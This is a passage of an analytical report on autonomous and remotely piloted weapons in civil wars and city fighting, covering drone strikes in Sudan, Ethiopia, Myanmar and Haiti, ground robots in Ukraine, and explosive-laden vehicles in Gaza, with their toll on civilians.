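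People had aimed the drone at a petrol station in an inhabited city, and it then flew badly. There is no sign that its software mistook the three people it killed for propane tanks. A pilot might have steered round the building, or seen the people and turned away, but a pilot with the same orders might also have killed them. Zaporizhzhia is therefore good evidence that drones without pilots crash into things and that some attackers will test them where civilians live. It doesn't show much about whether a machine can tell a fighter from a civilian, because this drone hadn't been given that task.

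### Sudan and other reported uses

GIGA's briefing states that autonomous weapons have been deployed in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, and in one place adds Yemen and Iran. If this is true of Sudan, it is the most important case for civil conflicts. But the briefing names no attack, type of weapon or source for Sudan, and its table of examples lists no weapon in use there. The table also includes the American Switchblade and the Iranian Shahed-136, which fall outside the briefing's own definition because it describes them as having a human in the loop. The briefing may be counting most modern attack drones as autonomous. Both sides in Sudan have used drones heavily, but this is not evidence that the drones choose whom to attack.

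Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said in July 2026 that the country's armed forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza reports no known deaths from them. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade have also described using the Bumblebee, a drone from a company of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), the drone's software picks out a target from a stored set, locks on and follows it to impact, with or without a pilot, even under jamming. That description could fit either terminal guidance or an autonomous weapon, depending on whether a soldier has marked the target before the pilot stops controlling the drone. Such accounts tend to omit that detail.

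Other groups are still developing such weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had stopped a Russian group from using its AI model Claude to develop a fully autonomous swarm of attack drones (The Insider, *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation*, 2026). This is evidence of demand, and that small teams now hope to build them with commercial tools. Nobody has linked that group's software to an attack.

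### What jamming explains

Both armies in Ukraine jam radio links heavily, and software has taken over the final stage of drone attacks first, then earlier stages. A pilot is most likely to lose the picture in the last stretch, when the drone drops low and nears whatever jammers protect the target. Terminal guidance solves this if the pilot can mark the target before losing the picture. But if the link fails two kilometres out and the camera can't make out a truck until one kilometre, the pilot can't mark it, and the drone will miss unless it recognises the truck by itself.

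This makes jamming the best-supported explanation for why armies want such weapons, but only a partial one. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable are also immune to jamming, and they keep a person in control, though their range is limited and the cable can snag or break. Another reason, which Kramer mentions, is that drone pilots have become prime targets. A drone that transmits nothing gives the enemy no signal to trace back to its crew or to warn that it is coming. One crew can also launch six such drones without needing six pilots.

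Small Wars Journal notes that drones flying without a constant live link are already fairly common in Ukraine. The ten quadcopters were unusual because they were allowed to choose their own targets. Many armies could therefore arrive at autonomous weapons through small steps, each solving a problem with the radio link.

The evidence so far fits the view of analysts who expected autonomous weapons to appear first in wars between capable armies. The two clearest cases come from such a war. The 2024 test also took place roughly where these analysts would have predicted, in a front-line area that most civilians had left. There is still no firm evidence that a government fighting insurgents has let weapons choose targets without a human pilot.

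The first civilians known to have died in such attacks were in the city of Zaporizhzhia, during what seem to have been tests. This fits badly with the other half of their forecast, that the first attacks would be in places with few civilians. Ukrainian air defence officials say Russia aimed these drones at petrol station pumps and tanks and at military recruitment centres. Nobody outside Russia knows why, but it may be because such objects are large, stand still and look much alike everywhere, which makes them easy for software to learn to recognise. If so, Russia chose the targets for ease of recognition and gave little weight to the civilians nearby.

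Heyns and Human Rights Watch had warned about attackers of that sort, but they mostly had in mind settings unlike Zaporizhzhia, which has air defences, a national army around it and reporters nearby. Russia used autonomy there to try out a weapon for a war against a capable enemy, not because the civilians harmed in the process were weak.

Jamming therefore explains fairly well which war produced autonomous weapons first, and the attacker's indifference to civilians explains where in that war some of them were used. A government in a civil war could buy the finished drone without ever having faced a jammer. Libya, where Turkish weapons arrived along with Turkish jammers, shows how quickly imported weapons can reach a civil war.

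Another possible reason Ukraine dominates the list is that its government collects wreckage, tracks radio signals and talks to the press. An autonomous attack leaves little other evidence. Small Wars Journal notes that there may be no operator's log and no video, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that on a jammed mission nobody can check what the drone saw. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned what the drones had been trained to look for only because the Russians had left a cheap computer unencrypted and some of the drones had failed to explode. In Sudan or Yemen, the same wreckage might well have been sold for scrap before anyone examined it.

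## How are uncrewed weapons used in today's civil wars?

As far as outsiders can tell, nearly all armed drones in today's civil wars either have a remote pilot or fly to fixed coordinates. In Sudan these drones now kill more civilians than all other weapons combined, and the governments of Ethiopia, Myanmar and Haiti use them too. Armies would probably give autonomous weapons the jobs their piloted drones already do, so those jobs are the best available guide.

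The drones differ greatly in size and range. Large ones take off from a runway, carry guided missiles and usually fly too high for shoulder-fired missiles to hit. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2 can stay airborne for more than twenty hours and operate up to 150 kilometres from its controllers, according to *The Myth of the Gamechanger* (Kurtz, Lacher and Tull, 2025). Small quadcopters drop bombs on targets directly below them. A pilot steers a first-person-view drone into its target using a camera in its nose. Long-range one-way drones fly hundreds of kilometres and explode at their targets.

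### Sudan

The war in Sudan began in April 2023 as a power struggle between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that the army had earlier used against rebels. This civil war is not very asymmetric, since both sides hold territory, have foreign backers and fly drones.

ACLED, a group that logs violent events around the world, recorded 515 drone strikes in Sudan in 2025. The strikes killed at least 2,670 people, including both fighters and civilians, according to ACLED's *How do escalating tensions in the Middle East affect the Sudan conflict?* (2026). There were 81 percent more strikes than in 2024 and nearly seven times as many deaths, so the average strike killed roughly four times as many people. Larger warheads, more crowded targets and better reporting could each explain part of the increase.

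In Sudan, drones killed more than 1,630 of the more than 2,230 civilians whose deaths the UN Human Rights Office confirmed for January to October 2026, according to a UN press release in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). For the first half of the year, the office counted at least 16 drone strikes on health facilities and 17 on fuel depots or tankers, as well as 20 that hit civilian vehicles and 39 that hit markets.

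Most drone strikes cause no recorded civilian casualties. Sky News' *Sudan shows how the nature of war is changing* (2026) reports that 52 of the 198 drone strikes ACLED logged in January and February 2026 caused civilian casualties. But those 52 strikes killed 478 people, an average of about nine each.

Both sides in Sudan's civil war have hit civilians far from the front lines. A UN fact-finding mission said army strikes killed at least 70 people at a teaching hospital in East Darfur (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes*). An army drone attack on a wedding in North Darfur in April 2026 killed 58 civilians, including 17 children, according to the Sudanese news outlet Dabanga. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) have recently targeted electricity and fuel sites, and the UN attributes to them 29 drone strikes on such sites across 11 states in just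 over two weeks from 20 October 2026. The blackouts interrupted dialysis, surgery and water supplies for people far from the fighting.

ACLED names Egypt, Russia, Iran and Turkey as suppliers of the Sudanese army's drone technology, and the United Arab Emirates as the supplier of the RSF's, through several African countries. The Emirates routinely deny backing the RSF militarily. According to the UN mission, up to 2,000 Colombian contractors helped the RSF operate and maintain its drones and other advanced weapons, so the number who flew drones must be smaller.

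Drones helped Sudan's army advance while it had far more of them than the Rapid Support Forces (RSF). By the end of January 2025, the army had carried out 373 recorded drone strikes and the RSF 31. Kurtz and colleagues consider the army's better access to drones a critical factor in its advances from early 2024, including the recapture of Wad Madani, a state capital. The RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, blamed Iranian drones for that defeat but promised that his men would get used to them. Even so, the army needed large ground offensives to retake the cities.

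The RSF has since acquired more and better drones. By April 2026, ACLED thought neither side was close to a decisive victory. In June it recorded 27 events involving drone strikes around El Obeid, an army-held city that the RSF had surrounded on three sides. This was the highest monthly total there since the war began, but ACLED's *Can RSF seize El Obeid* still described a stalemate. Once both sides had plenty of drones, the main change was that more places came under attack.

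### Ethiopia

War between Ethiopia's federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front resumed in September 2026, after a truce of almost four years. The government is also fighting rebels in neighbouring Amhara. In late September the Tigrayan rebels were advancing, according to AFP's *Tigray TV station hit by drone, rebels advance in north Ethiopia* (2026). A month later, AFP's *Drone strikes in Ethiopia kill at least 25* reported that the government had used its large supply of drones "to win a decisive advantage". If that advantage lasts, Ethiopia will be the clearest example among these four cases of drones changing the course of a war, but it is too early to judge after a few weeks of fighting.

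Kurtz and colleagues argue that large drones are likely to give a clear strategic advantage only if the enemy lacks drones and the means to shoot them down, fights in the open, and has little cover. Chad comes close to meeting all three conditions, because its rebels have to drive across open desert to threaten the capital. Rebels who advance on Ethiopian towns also expose themselves, though Tigray's mountains give them more cover. They could return to guerrilla war, as jihadist groups in Mali did under air attack, which would make drones less useful.

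The United Arab Emirates, Turkey and Iran have driven the spread of large armed drones in Africa since 2019, and Ethiopia has flown drones from all three.

In October 2026, drone strikes in four places in Ethiopia killed at least 44 civilians. allAfrica's *Drone Strikes Kill Civilians Including IDPs in Tigray's Shiraro and Adwa* (2026) reported nine deaths at a camp for displaced people in Shiraro. Sixteen people died at another camp, in Amhara, where a witness said a drone struck at least five times, about fifteen minutes apart, while people were inside their shelters, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026). Two strikes in Medebay Terer killed seven people. Another strike killed twelve people in the town of Rama as they collected sorghum from the road, where a strike had hit a grain truck the night before, according to Anadolu's *Drone strike kills 12 civilians collecting grain in Ethiopia’s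 Tigray region*. These figures come mostly from residents, local officials and hospitals, and the true number for the month is almost certainly higher.

The military results of drone strikes are harder to check. In November an unnamed commander claimed that federal drones had killed 98 Tigrayan troops in the district of Irob. Ncube (2026), in *Commander Claims Drones Killed 98 in Tigray*, could not confirm the claim, and ACLED had logged no such strike. When a drone hits a market or a camp, survivors talk to reporters and the wounded reach a hospital, but the only account of a strike on a column of fighters may come from a commander. The public record therefore contains more about the harm drones do to civilians than about what they achieve against fighters.

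### Myanmar

Myanmar's army has fighter jets, so it does not depend on drones to reach its enemies. ACLED counted more than a dozen mass killings by the military in 2026 up to late July, with over 450 civilians dead, according to Reuters' *Myanmar military escalates civilian killings under new command, monitor reports* (2026). That count covers all weapons, not only drones.

Local journalists in Myanmar describe smaller drone attacks. In August 2026, an army drone dropped two heavy bombs on a group of villagers in Karenni State and killed five, including a five-month-old baby, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta Drone Strike Kills Five Civilians, Including Infant, in Karenni State*. In September, a first-person-view drone hit a village in Rakhine State at two in the morning and killed a 63-year-old woman who had already fled fighting elsewhere, according to Burma News International's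 *Myanmar Junta Drone Attack Kills Displaced Elderly Woman in Rakhine State*.

The supplier is harder to name in Myanmar than in Sudan. Kurtz and colleagues point out that rebels as well as states can get small drones, and many of those in Myanmar are adapted Chinese commercial models. Resistance groups used such drones in large numbers before Myanmar's army did, so the army's own fleet may have done more to offset the rebels' advantage than to give the government one. The village in Rakhine was in territory held by the Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group, and being able to kill someone there did not bring Myanmar's army any closer to governing it.

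### Haiti

Haiti's government is fighting gangs that control much of the capital, Port-au-Prince. This is a civil conflict in the broad sense, though perhaps not a civil war by Kalyvas's definition. Armed violence of all kinds killed 4,595 people in Haiti from January through October 2026, according to The Rio Times' *UN Counts 4,595 Killed in Haiti This Year* (2026).

In Haiti, a private military company flies drones in support of some of the security forces' operations. From July to September, the UN recorded 1,626 people killed or injured, more than half of them in the security forces' ground and air operations against gangs, according to Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026). More than 16 percent of the victims of those operations, or at least 130 people, had no link to a gang. That figure includes ground raids as well as drone strikes, so it is an upper limit on the number of bystanders harmed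 by the drones. The UN also documented attacks with explosive drones that killed at least four people, two of them children.

Someone correctly identified as a gang member may be a child whom the gang recruited by force. In August, at least 32 forcibly recruited boys aged 14 to 16 died in fighting with the security forces in the town of Gressier. A drone pilot who saw one of them with a rifle would have correctly identified him as an armed gang member.

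The campaign has hurt the gangs without defeating them. Security operations earlier in the year drove gangs out of the neighbourhoods of Bel Air and La Saline, but gang members gradually returned. A UN-authorised force that could help hold such areas has not yet fully deployed. Haiti's gangs hide among residents in a dense city, nearly the opposite of the conditions in Chad.

### What autonomy would add to each task

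Fighters in these wars use uncrewed weapons for the same few tasks. The table's second column lists documented uses of drones that people flew or programmed. The last column is a projection, because there is no firm evidence that anyone has used autonomous weapons for these tasks in a civil war.

| Task | Documented use | What limits the attacker now | What autonomy might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting leaders | A Tuareg commander in Mali, 2024 | Knowing where the leader is | Little, unless he has a jammer |
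| Striking distant towns | RSF strikes on power and fuel sites | Range, air defence and accuracy | Better aim at one kind of object |
| Holding roads | Strikes on RSF supply trucks | Crews to watch long routes | More drones per operator |
| Terrorising a population | Repeated strikes on villages and camps | Very little | More attacks with fewer people |
| Supporting troops | Strikes on RSF troops around Khartoum | Jamming | Attacks that survive a lost link |

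Leaders are few and hard to find. Mali's army had flown its TB2 drones for two years before it reported a successful strike on an important target, the Tuareg leader Fahad Ag Almahmoud. In June 2026 the RSF struck several places in Khartoum amid claims that it was aiming at military leaders, according to Sudan War Monitor's *Civilian Toll Mounts as Drone Warfare Expands Across Sudan*, but such claims are hard to verify. The hard part of killing a leader is getting a reliable report of where he is sleeping. An army that has such a report can spare a pilot for an afternoon. Even if the leader's guards have a jammer, terminal guidance would often be enough to complete the strike.

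Attacking distant towns is a different problem because buildings don't move. The RSF's bases in Darfur are about 1,500 kilometres from Port Sudan, where the army-backed government had moved, and SpaceWar reports that covering that distance requires long-range drones. In September 2025, satellite images showed large numbers of long-range drones and launchers at Nyala, the RSF's main air base in Darfur. A researcher quoted in Arab News' *How foreign-backed drones are fueling atrocities in Sudan and prolonging conflict* said the operators may control the drones by satellite, so they could be anywhere.

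A drone can hit a power station without choosing the target itself, because somebody can enter the coordinates beforehand. Software that recognises objects could help it hit a transformer rather than the car park, or find the site when jamming blocks satellite navigation. The Russian drone that flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia apparently used such software, and adding it would be a small change to what the RSF already does. But the benefit depends on how much the attacker cares about accuracy. A near miss may divert the army's attention almost as well as a hit, and one analyst told SpaceWar that this diversion is the RSF's main objective in these attacks.

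The case for autonomy is strongest on roads, because watching a long road takes many crews. Sudan Transparency and Policy Tracker (2026) describes frequent army strikes on the RSF's supply routes, and ACLED cites reports that Egyptian drones have attacked RSF trucks near the border with Libya. If one drone can watch 40 kilometres of road, watching the roughly 800 kilometres between Khartoum and El Fasher, in Darfur, would take twenty drones in the air at all times. With one pilot for each drone and three shifts a day, that requires sixty pilots, plus more to cover illness and leave. If one person could supervise ten drones, the same shifts would need six people.

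Most of that saving, however, comes from automating the search, not from letting the drone decide to attack. On a quiet desert road, software could alert a supervisor to each truck, and the supervisor would have time to look at it. Full autonomy would save more work only if trucks came faster than one person could check them, or if the link to the drone failed.

Autonomy would also not help with the hardest part of the task, telling a military truck from a trader's. The truck attacked in Rama was privately owned and carrying grain for local traders. It is unclear whether its attackers mistook it for a military vehicle or meant to stop the grain. An autonomous drone that attacked trucks on that road would probably have hit it too.

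Terrorising people requires the least technology. In a village in eastern Myanmar, teachers sent the children out of school when they noticed a drone circling, and two children who hid under a pumpkin vine were killed, according to Burma News International's *Junta Drone Strike on Village in Nanmekhon Township Kills Two Children*. A Sudanese man told Sky News that he and his neighbours run to the river or a foxhole when they hear a drone. People would fear the drones whether a person or a program flew them. An attacker who is content to hit anyone can already do so with a cheap quadcopter and a pilot with little training. Autonomy could make such attacks more frequent, and fewer people would be able to refuse an order or testify about it later.

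On the front line in Sudan, the reasons for autonomy are closest to those in Ukraine. The army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) have both used Chinese-made jammers, and by September 2025 the army was fielding drones that military sources called "anti-jamming", according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudan's army, RSF escalate conflict with advanced drone warfare* (2025). These drones could have a better antenna, navigation that works without satellites, or software that follows a target, and only some kinds of such software would make them autonomous. Jamming is therefore already a reason for more autonomy in Sudan, but it is a much weaker reason in a Myanmar village or a Port-au-Prince neighbourhood.

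Autonomy might also make an armed group less dependent on foreign crews. The Colombians in Sudan served as drone pilots, artillerymen and instructors, according to Africanews (2026). Software could replace some of the pilots, but somebody would still have to repair, load and launch the drones and tell them where to go. The group would also need its supplier to update the software, for instance to recognise a new type of vehicle. It would probably depend less on foreign pilots but more on foreign engineers, who can work from abroad.

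If software did the pilots' work, foreign involvement would be harder to prove, because there would be fewer phones to track and fewer people to interview. Researchers tracked 50 phones and other devices that the Colombian fighters used, and found traces of them at a military training site in Abu Dhabi. Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* (2026) verified videos of foreign contractors, apparently Colombian, fighting in El Fasher during the RSF's capture of the city, and one contractor described training RSF recruits near Nyala.

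## What would robots do in a city fight?

A drone can hit a house in Port-au-Prince or El Obeid, but an army that wants to take a city usually has to find out who is in the other houses too. This makes cities very dangerous to attack. Soldiers may see an enemy a kilometre away in open country, but only as far as the next corner in a street or the next landing in a stairwell. Any room may hold a gunman who has had weeks to choose where to sit and which wall to shoot through. Tunnels let defenders reappear behind the attackers. Shelling often makes the attack harder, because rubble blocks vehicles and gives almost as much cover as the building did. Some residents always stay, because they are old or ill, have nowhere to go, or cannot get past the defenders. Soldiers outside a closed door therefore don't know whether a fighter, a bomb or a family is behind it.

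Anthony King, a scholar of war at the University of Exeter, argues in *Urban Warfare in the Twenty-First Century* (2021) that smaller armies have made urban battles slower and more common. "Mass armies swamped cities", he writes in a passage quoted by the Australian Army Research Centre, whereas "today cities envelop the Armed Force". *Urban insurgency in the twenty-first century* (King, 2022) puts Western armies at a third or a quarter of their Cold War size. They no longer have enough troops to fill a city, so they gather at a few important points inside it and fight what King calls micro-sieges, each over a district or a few blocks. The second edition of *Urban Warfare* adds battles in Gaza and Ukraine. Small Wars Journal's *Book Review* (2025) summarises the book's account of city fighting as a slow war of position, in which troops edge forward behind heavy artillery.

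The battle for Mosul, in northern Iraq, lasted from 16 October 2016 to 20 July 2017, according to Spencer and Geroux (2021) in *Urban Warfare Project Case Study #2*. Between 3,000 and 12,000 Islamic State fighters defended the city against more than 100,000 attackers. According to The Dupuy Institute, Iraqi forces took 15 days to reach the city and 251 more to capture it. Nearly 900,000 civilians fled. InterAction (2017), an alliance of aid groups, found no comprehensive estimate of civilian deaths that separated those caused by each side. By then the American-led coalition had acknowledged 735 civilian deaths from its operations, but that figure covered all of Iraq and Syria since 2014.

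Mosul is an awkward case for King, because the attackers outnumbered the defenders by at least eight to one and the siege still took nine months. According to the blog Musings on Iraq (2017), only the battalions of Iraq's Counter Terrorism Service could clear buildings effectively, and probably no more than 2,700 of their men were fighting in the city at any one time. Most of the other units in the east of the city followed behind them to search again or hold cleared ground. The service lost about 40 percent of its manpower in the battle, according to a Pentagon figure cited in Antiwar.com's *US-Trained Elite Iraqi Forces Lost 40% of Manpower in Mosul*. The attackers had plenty of other soldiers, so robots would have to replace the few who could clear buildings.

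### Getting into a building

Machines are already good at scouting. A small quadcopter can fly through a window and film the room. If a gunman shoots it down, the soldiers outside lose a drone but learn where he is. The quadcopter can't open a door or look inside a wardrobe. Eyal Zamir, Israel's chief of staff, said in November 2026 that the army now frequently sends robots into a battle area ahead of its soldiers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Robots being used to reduce risks to soldiers in combat*. The army has also discussed sending special robots into tunnels and homes that may contain booby traps.

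After scouting a building, an attacker has to break through whatever protects it, such as barricades, mines and walls. Israel's Panda kit makes the D9, a huge armoured bulldozer, driverless. *Meet Panda, IDF’s driverless D9 bulldozer built to take the first fire* (Shahaf, 2026) describes an operator steering it with a tablet and a PlayStation-like controller. The operator can also assign it a task, such as clearing a route or building an earth bank of a given size, and leave it to work. The bulldozer can drive and dig autonomously, and could crush somebody hiding along the route, but it isn't an autonomous weapon because it doesn't select anyone to attack.

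Ukrainian units use ground robots to deliver explosives. In January 2026, a Ukrainian brigade released footage of a robot carrying twelve anti-tank mines into an attack on Russian troops sheltering in a building, according to the Lowy Institute. This works if everyone inside is an enemy soldier, but it doesn't help an army that wants to search the building.

Clearing rooms is much harder for a machine. Soldiers enter fast, each covering a different corner, and have a second or two to judge whether anyone inside is armed before they move on to the next room. Reuters journalists who visited NC13, a Ukrainian unit that fights with ground robots, reported that the machines struggle with obstacles and cannot clear a building or a trench as infantry can (*Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, The Jerusalem Post).

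Ground robots would have trouble in a city partly because of their shape. Noone (2026) writes in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* that most ground robots in Ukraine look like flatbed trolleys with caterpillar tracks. Such a machine can carry ammunition along a farm track but would not get far up a staircase full of broken concrete. The streets in Mosul's Old City were too narrow for vehicles, and an American general told Defense One that it was "a dismounted fight". Robert Tollast, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute in London, expects four-legged robots to be used because in theory they could cross such ground. The Ukrainian army thinks humanoid robots are too heavy and expensive, and they often fall over.

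Robots would also struggle to keep radio contact, most of all in tunnels, because concrete and earth block signals much as a jammer does. Ukraine's ground robots rely heavily on Starlink satellite terminals, which need a view of the sky, so a link that works in a field would fail in a cellar. A fibre-optic cable avoids this problem but can catch on obstacles such as door frames. A robot that loses its link has to stop, turn back or carry on without an operator.

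Losing radio contact in tunnels is a better reason for autonomy than most governments have in a civil conflict, because it happens even when the insurgents have no jammers. But a machine in a tunnel mainly needs to navigate on its own. It can map the tunnel and return with pictures for people to study. An army would need an autonomous weapon there only if it wanted the machine to attack whoever it met while out of contact, and in Gaza that could have been a hostage.

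### Demolition in Gaza

Destroying a building by remote control is far easier than searching it. In Gaza, Israel did this with M113s, American armoured personnel carriers that it had bought in the 1970s and later mothballed because they protected soldiers poorly. The army packed them with explosives, drove them, with nobody aboard, up to buildings and detonated them. An Israeli reporter who saw the remains of one in southern Gaza wrote, in a passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that the army sent such vehicles in "autonomously". The word seems to mean only that they had no crew. There is no sign that the vehicles chose where to go, so they were crude, remotely piloted weapons.

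Malay Mail (2026) carried a Reuters investigation of how Israel used vehicles packed with explosives in Gaza City. Three military experts estimated that each vehicle held between one and three tonnes of explosives. Two experts who examined footage of the wreckage said the blast could bring down a multi-storey building. Satellite images showed that about 650 buildings in and around the Sabra and Tel al-Hawa districts were gone after six weeks in September and October 2025, or roughly sixteen a day. Air strikes destroyed some of them, and Reuters could not establish how many the vehicles destroyed. A spokesman for Gaza's civil defence said the army set off as many as twenty vehicles a day, which would amount to between 20 and 60 tonnes of explosives at the experts' estimated loads. The Israeli army did not give a number.

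Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Hamas had put explosives in "just about every single building" in the areas people had left, and that the blasts set these traps off. Hamas denied it. The army estimated that the vehicles had neutralised thousands of explosive charges and saved many soldiers, according to JNS, an Israeli-focused news agency. Ajith Sunghay, head of the United Nations human rights office for the Palestinian territories, replied that the chance of traps in some buildings could not justify mass destruction.

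The United States had paused deliveries of the 2,000-pound Mark 84, the largest bomb that Israel drops from aircraft, and sales of D9 bulldozers because of how Israel was using both in residential areas. The army already had M113s in storage, and an Israeli security source told Reuters that it turned to them partly because of these restrictions.

Most residents left after Israeli warnings, but not all of them got one. Hesham Badawi told Reuters he received no warning before an explosion on 14 September destroyed his family's five-storey house, leaving him and 41 relatives homeless. He said his relatives escaped "by a miracle". Reuters could not verify every detail. A soldier who carries charges into a house will probably notice that people live there, whereas someone steering a vehicle from a distance sees mainly the front wall. A bomber's crew sees even less, so whether remote demolition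 makes such mistakes more likely depends on whether it replaces hand-placed charges or bombing.

The vehicles were still dangerous after the ceasefire. Residents who came home found some of them unexploded in the rubble and did not know where the rest were, according to Al Jazeera's *Israel’s exploding robots still terrorise Gaza neighbourhoods* (2025).

### Guarding what has been cleared

A searched building stays safe only while somebody watches it. The Times of Israel (2025) reported that Hamas regrouped in districts that Israeli troops had entered and then left, and set traps for the soldiers' return. An army that cannot spare troops to guard buildings has to search them repeatedly, which makes demolishing them more tempting.

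Robots could do some of this guarding. The Lowy Institute mentions a Ukrainian robot with a machine gun that reportedly held a position for about 45 days. But most ground robots last about 24 hours before the battery dies or the enemy destroys them, according to the Deccan Herald, and soldiers still have to come and hold the ground, or at least change the batteries. Robots might last longer in a recaptured city, where there are power sockets and possibly fewer enemy drones.

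Anyone who walks towards a front-line trench is probably a soldier, but people come back to a recaptured street to fetch documents, feed a cat or look for relatives, so a guard there has to ask them who they are. A camera with a loudspeaker and a remote operator could do that. A gun that fired at movement would kill returning civilians.

### Ukraine's attacks without infantry

Ukraine has publicly sent ground robots into more attacks than any other country. The Star's *The killer robots are coming* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2025 the Ukrainian army sent robots to attack a Russian trench in the Kharkiv region after soldiers had died trying to storm it. Al Jazeera's *What do Ukraine’s robot soldiers mean for the future of warfare?* reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in April 2026 that uncrewed machines alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war. It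 is unclear whether he meant the attack on that trench or a later one.

One attack that Noone describes comes closer to fighting in a town. Five Russian soldiers had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and occupied a few small buildings north of Dobropillya, in Donetsk region. Operators killed all five using two ground robots and three aerial drones, with no troops nearby. The coordination was impressive, but the operators apparently knew who was inside and wanted to kill everyone there, so they did not have to search a block of flats for five men among two hundred residents.

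Larger attacks do not always work. In November 2026 Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without soldiers, and Russian drones stopped them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Axe thinks the defeat will matter little, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands and a later wave may get through. An army can accept such a loss when it loses only machines, which is a real change from Mosul.

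Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, but that total includes carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded as well as fighting. Audacy reported that the director of Tencore, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, expected demand for around 40,000 ground robots in 2026, with only 10 to 15 percent of them armed.

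People also still control the guns. A deputy commander of a Ukrainian tank battalion told Audacy that robots can misidentify people or attack a civilian, so an operator must make the final decision. Technical limits also restrain the robots. According to Noone, even the latest machine vision has trouble steering a vehicle across churned-up ground, so a robot that loses its link may not get close enough to shoot anyone.

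### Surrendering to a machine

In January 2026 DevDroid, a Ukrainian defence company, released a video of three Russian soldiers coming out of a ruined alley with their hands up. A ground robot points a machine gun at them, a voice from the robot gives orders, and they crouch down. The Lowy Institute says a surrender near Lyman that month, also by three soldiers, was probably the first to a Ukrainian ground robot, but there may have been earlier ones. NV's *Third Army Corps forms assault robot company* (2025) reported that NC13's army corps said in September 2025 that its robots had captured enemy troops.

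These men surrendered to an operator who could recognise their raised hands through a camera, wait, and tell them where to go. Handling prisoners from a distance is harder, because somebody has to search them for grenades, keep them from running off and get them past other people's drones. Until soldiers arrive, the robot can only keep its gun on them or lead them towards its own side. The five men near Dobropillya never heard the machines that killed them, so they had no chance to give up.

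Robots can also do only part of the work of helping the wounded. Ukraine uses ground robots to bring injured soldiers back from places where an ambulance would be destroyed. But these robots can't stop bleeding, and someone has to lift an unconscious person onto them.

An autonomous weapon would have to recognise a surrender without human help. Three soldiers leaving an alley together with their hands up are about as clear a case as it would meet. But a man with a broken arm can't raise both hands, and one lying under a collapsed ceiling may not be able to raise either. In a city, many of the people who come out with their hands up would be residents trying to leave. An operator can wave them through, but a machine that can only classify people as enemies or prisoners would misclassify them.

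### Would robots spare a district or flatten it?

Some people expect robots to make city fighting less deadly because a robot can wait before it shoots. A soldier at a door who waits to see whether the figure in the dark is armed may die, so he may shoot first or throw in a grenade. If a robot waits and its operator guesses wrong, the army loses only a machine. The operator could therefore follow rules that would be too dangerous for infantry, such as never firing until someone fires at the robot. In Novyny.LIVE's *War is moving into cities*, Aviv Bar Zohar, an Israeli air force reserve colonel, makes the narrower claim that the aerial view from unarmed machines sometimes helps to reduce harm to civilians.

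The argument is sound but incomplete. The DevDroid video gives it some support, since the gun's operator held fire while three enemy soldiers walked out. But DevDroid makes military robots and would be unlikely to release a video of a surrender that went wrong. A commander whose soldiers face less risk can also choose to attack more often or move faster. Zamir said Israel sends robots in first to protect soldiers, and Stewart lists the wish to protect one's own forces among the main trends behind uncrewed weapons. Armies could still use ground robots to be more patient with civilians, but there is little public evidence that any has done so.

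Others expect robots to make it cheaper to destroy a district than to search it. Gaza offers only limited support for this. The Israeli reporter who saw the wrecked M113 wrote that such vehicles had become "the cheaper alternative", but he was comparing them with air strikes, not with sending soldiers to search. Armies also flatten districts without robots. Eight months of air strikes largely levelled Mosul's Old City, according to Defense One. An army that believes it has to destroy a district will find a way to do it. Danny Orbach, an Israeli military historian, told Reuters that Israel's army had been unprepared for tunnels and traps on this scale and had concluded that it could fight such a war only by destroying every building above ground.

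The shortages are better evidence of what uncrewed vehicles changed. Without uncrewed M113s, Israel might have slowed its demolitions or searched more buildings when it ran low on bombs and bulldozers. Officers said in September 2025 that use of the M113s had tripled, according to The Jerusalem Post. The vehicles therefore probably let some of the destruction happen sooner, although nobody can say how much.

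Both predictions could come true in turn, because robots are making demolition easier sooner than they are making searches easier. Today's machines can take over nearly all the dangerous work of demolition, since driving up to a wall is easy. They can do only the beginning of a search, and soldiers still have to clear the rooms and guard the street. Panda's developers are working towards one operator controlling a whole fleet, which would reduce the number of soldiers needed for demolition even further. For the next few years, robots will probably lead an army that is short of infantry to destroy buildings rather than search them. If machines learn to climb stairs, open doors and find explosives reliably, the balance could shift towards searching, unless the army wants the district empty. An army that knows which three houses in a street contain traps has no military reason to blow up the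 other forty.

So far, none of this has depended on weapons that choose their own targets. People selected the buildings in Gaza and fired the guns in Ukraine. Room clearing is the task most likely to change that, because a robot that goes through a door may lose its radio link just as it meets someone. An armed robot would then have a second or two to hold fire or decide by itself whether the person was a gunman or a resident.

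## Can a machine tell a fighter from a civilian?

Better cameras only partly solve the problem of telling a fighter from a civilian. Good software can tell a pickup from a tractor and, in decent light, a rifle from a spade, which is enough to find a uniformed army. But in a civil conflict, a man with a rifle may be a rebel, a policeman or a shepherd worried about thieves. Machines can probably recognise a few acts of fighting while they happen, but there is little evidence that they can identify the members of an armed group without misidentifying many of their neighbours as members.

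### The legal test

Distinction is the legal duty to attack only fighters and military objects. A uniform usually settles the matter for soldiers. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a "direct part in hostilities", a phrase that the treaties do not define. The ICRC published its interpretation in 2009. It is not binding, and some governments reject parts of it, but it is the usual starting point. Under this interpretation, an act counts as direct participation if it meets three conditions:

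- It is likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
- It causes that harm directly, or is an essential part of an operation that does.
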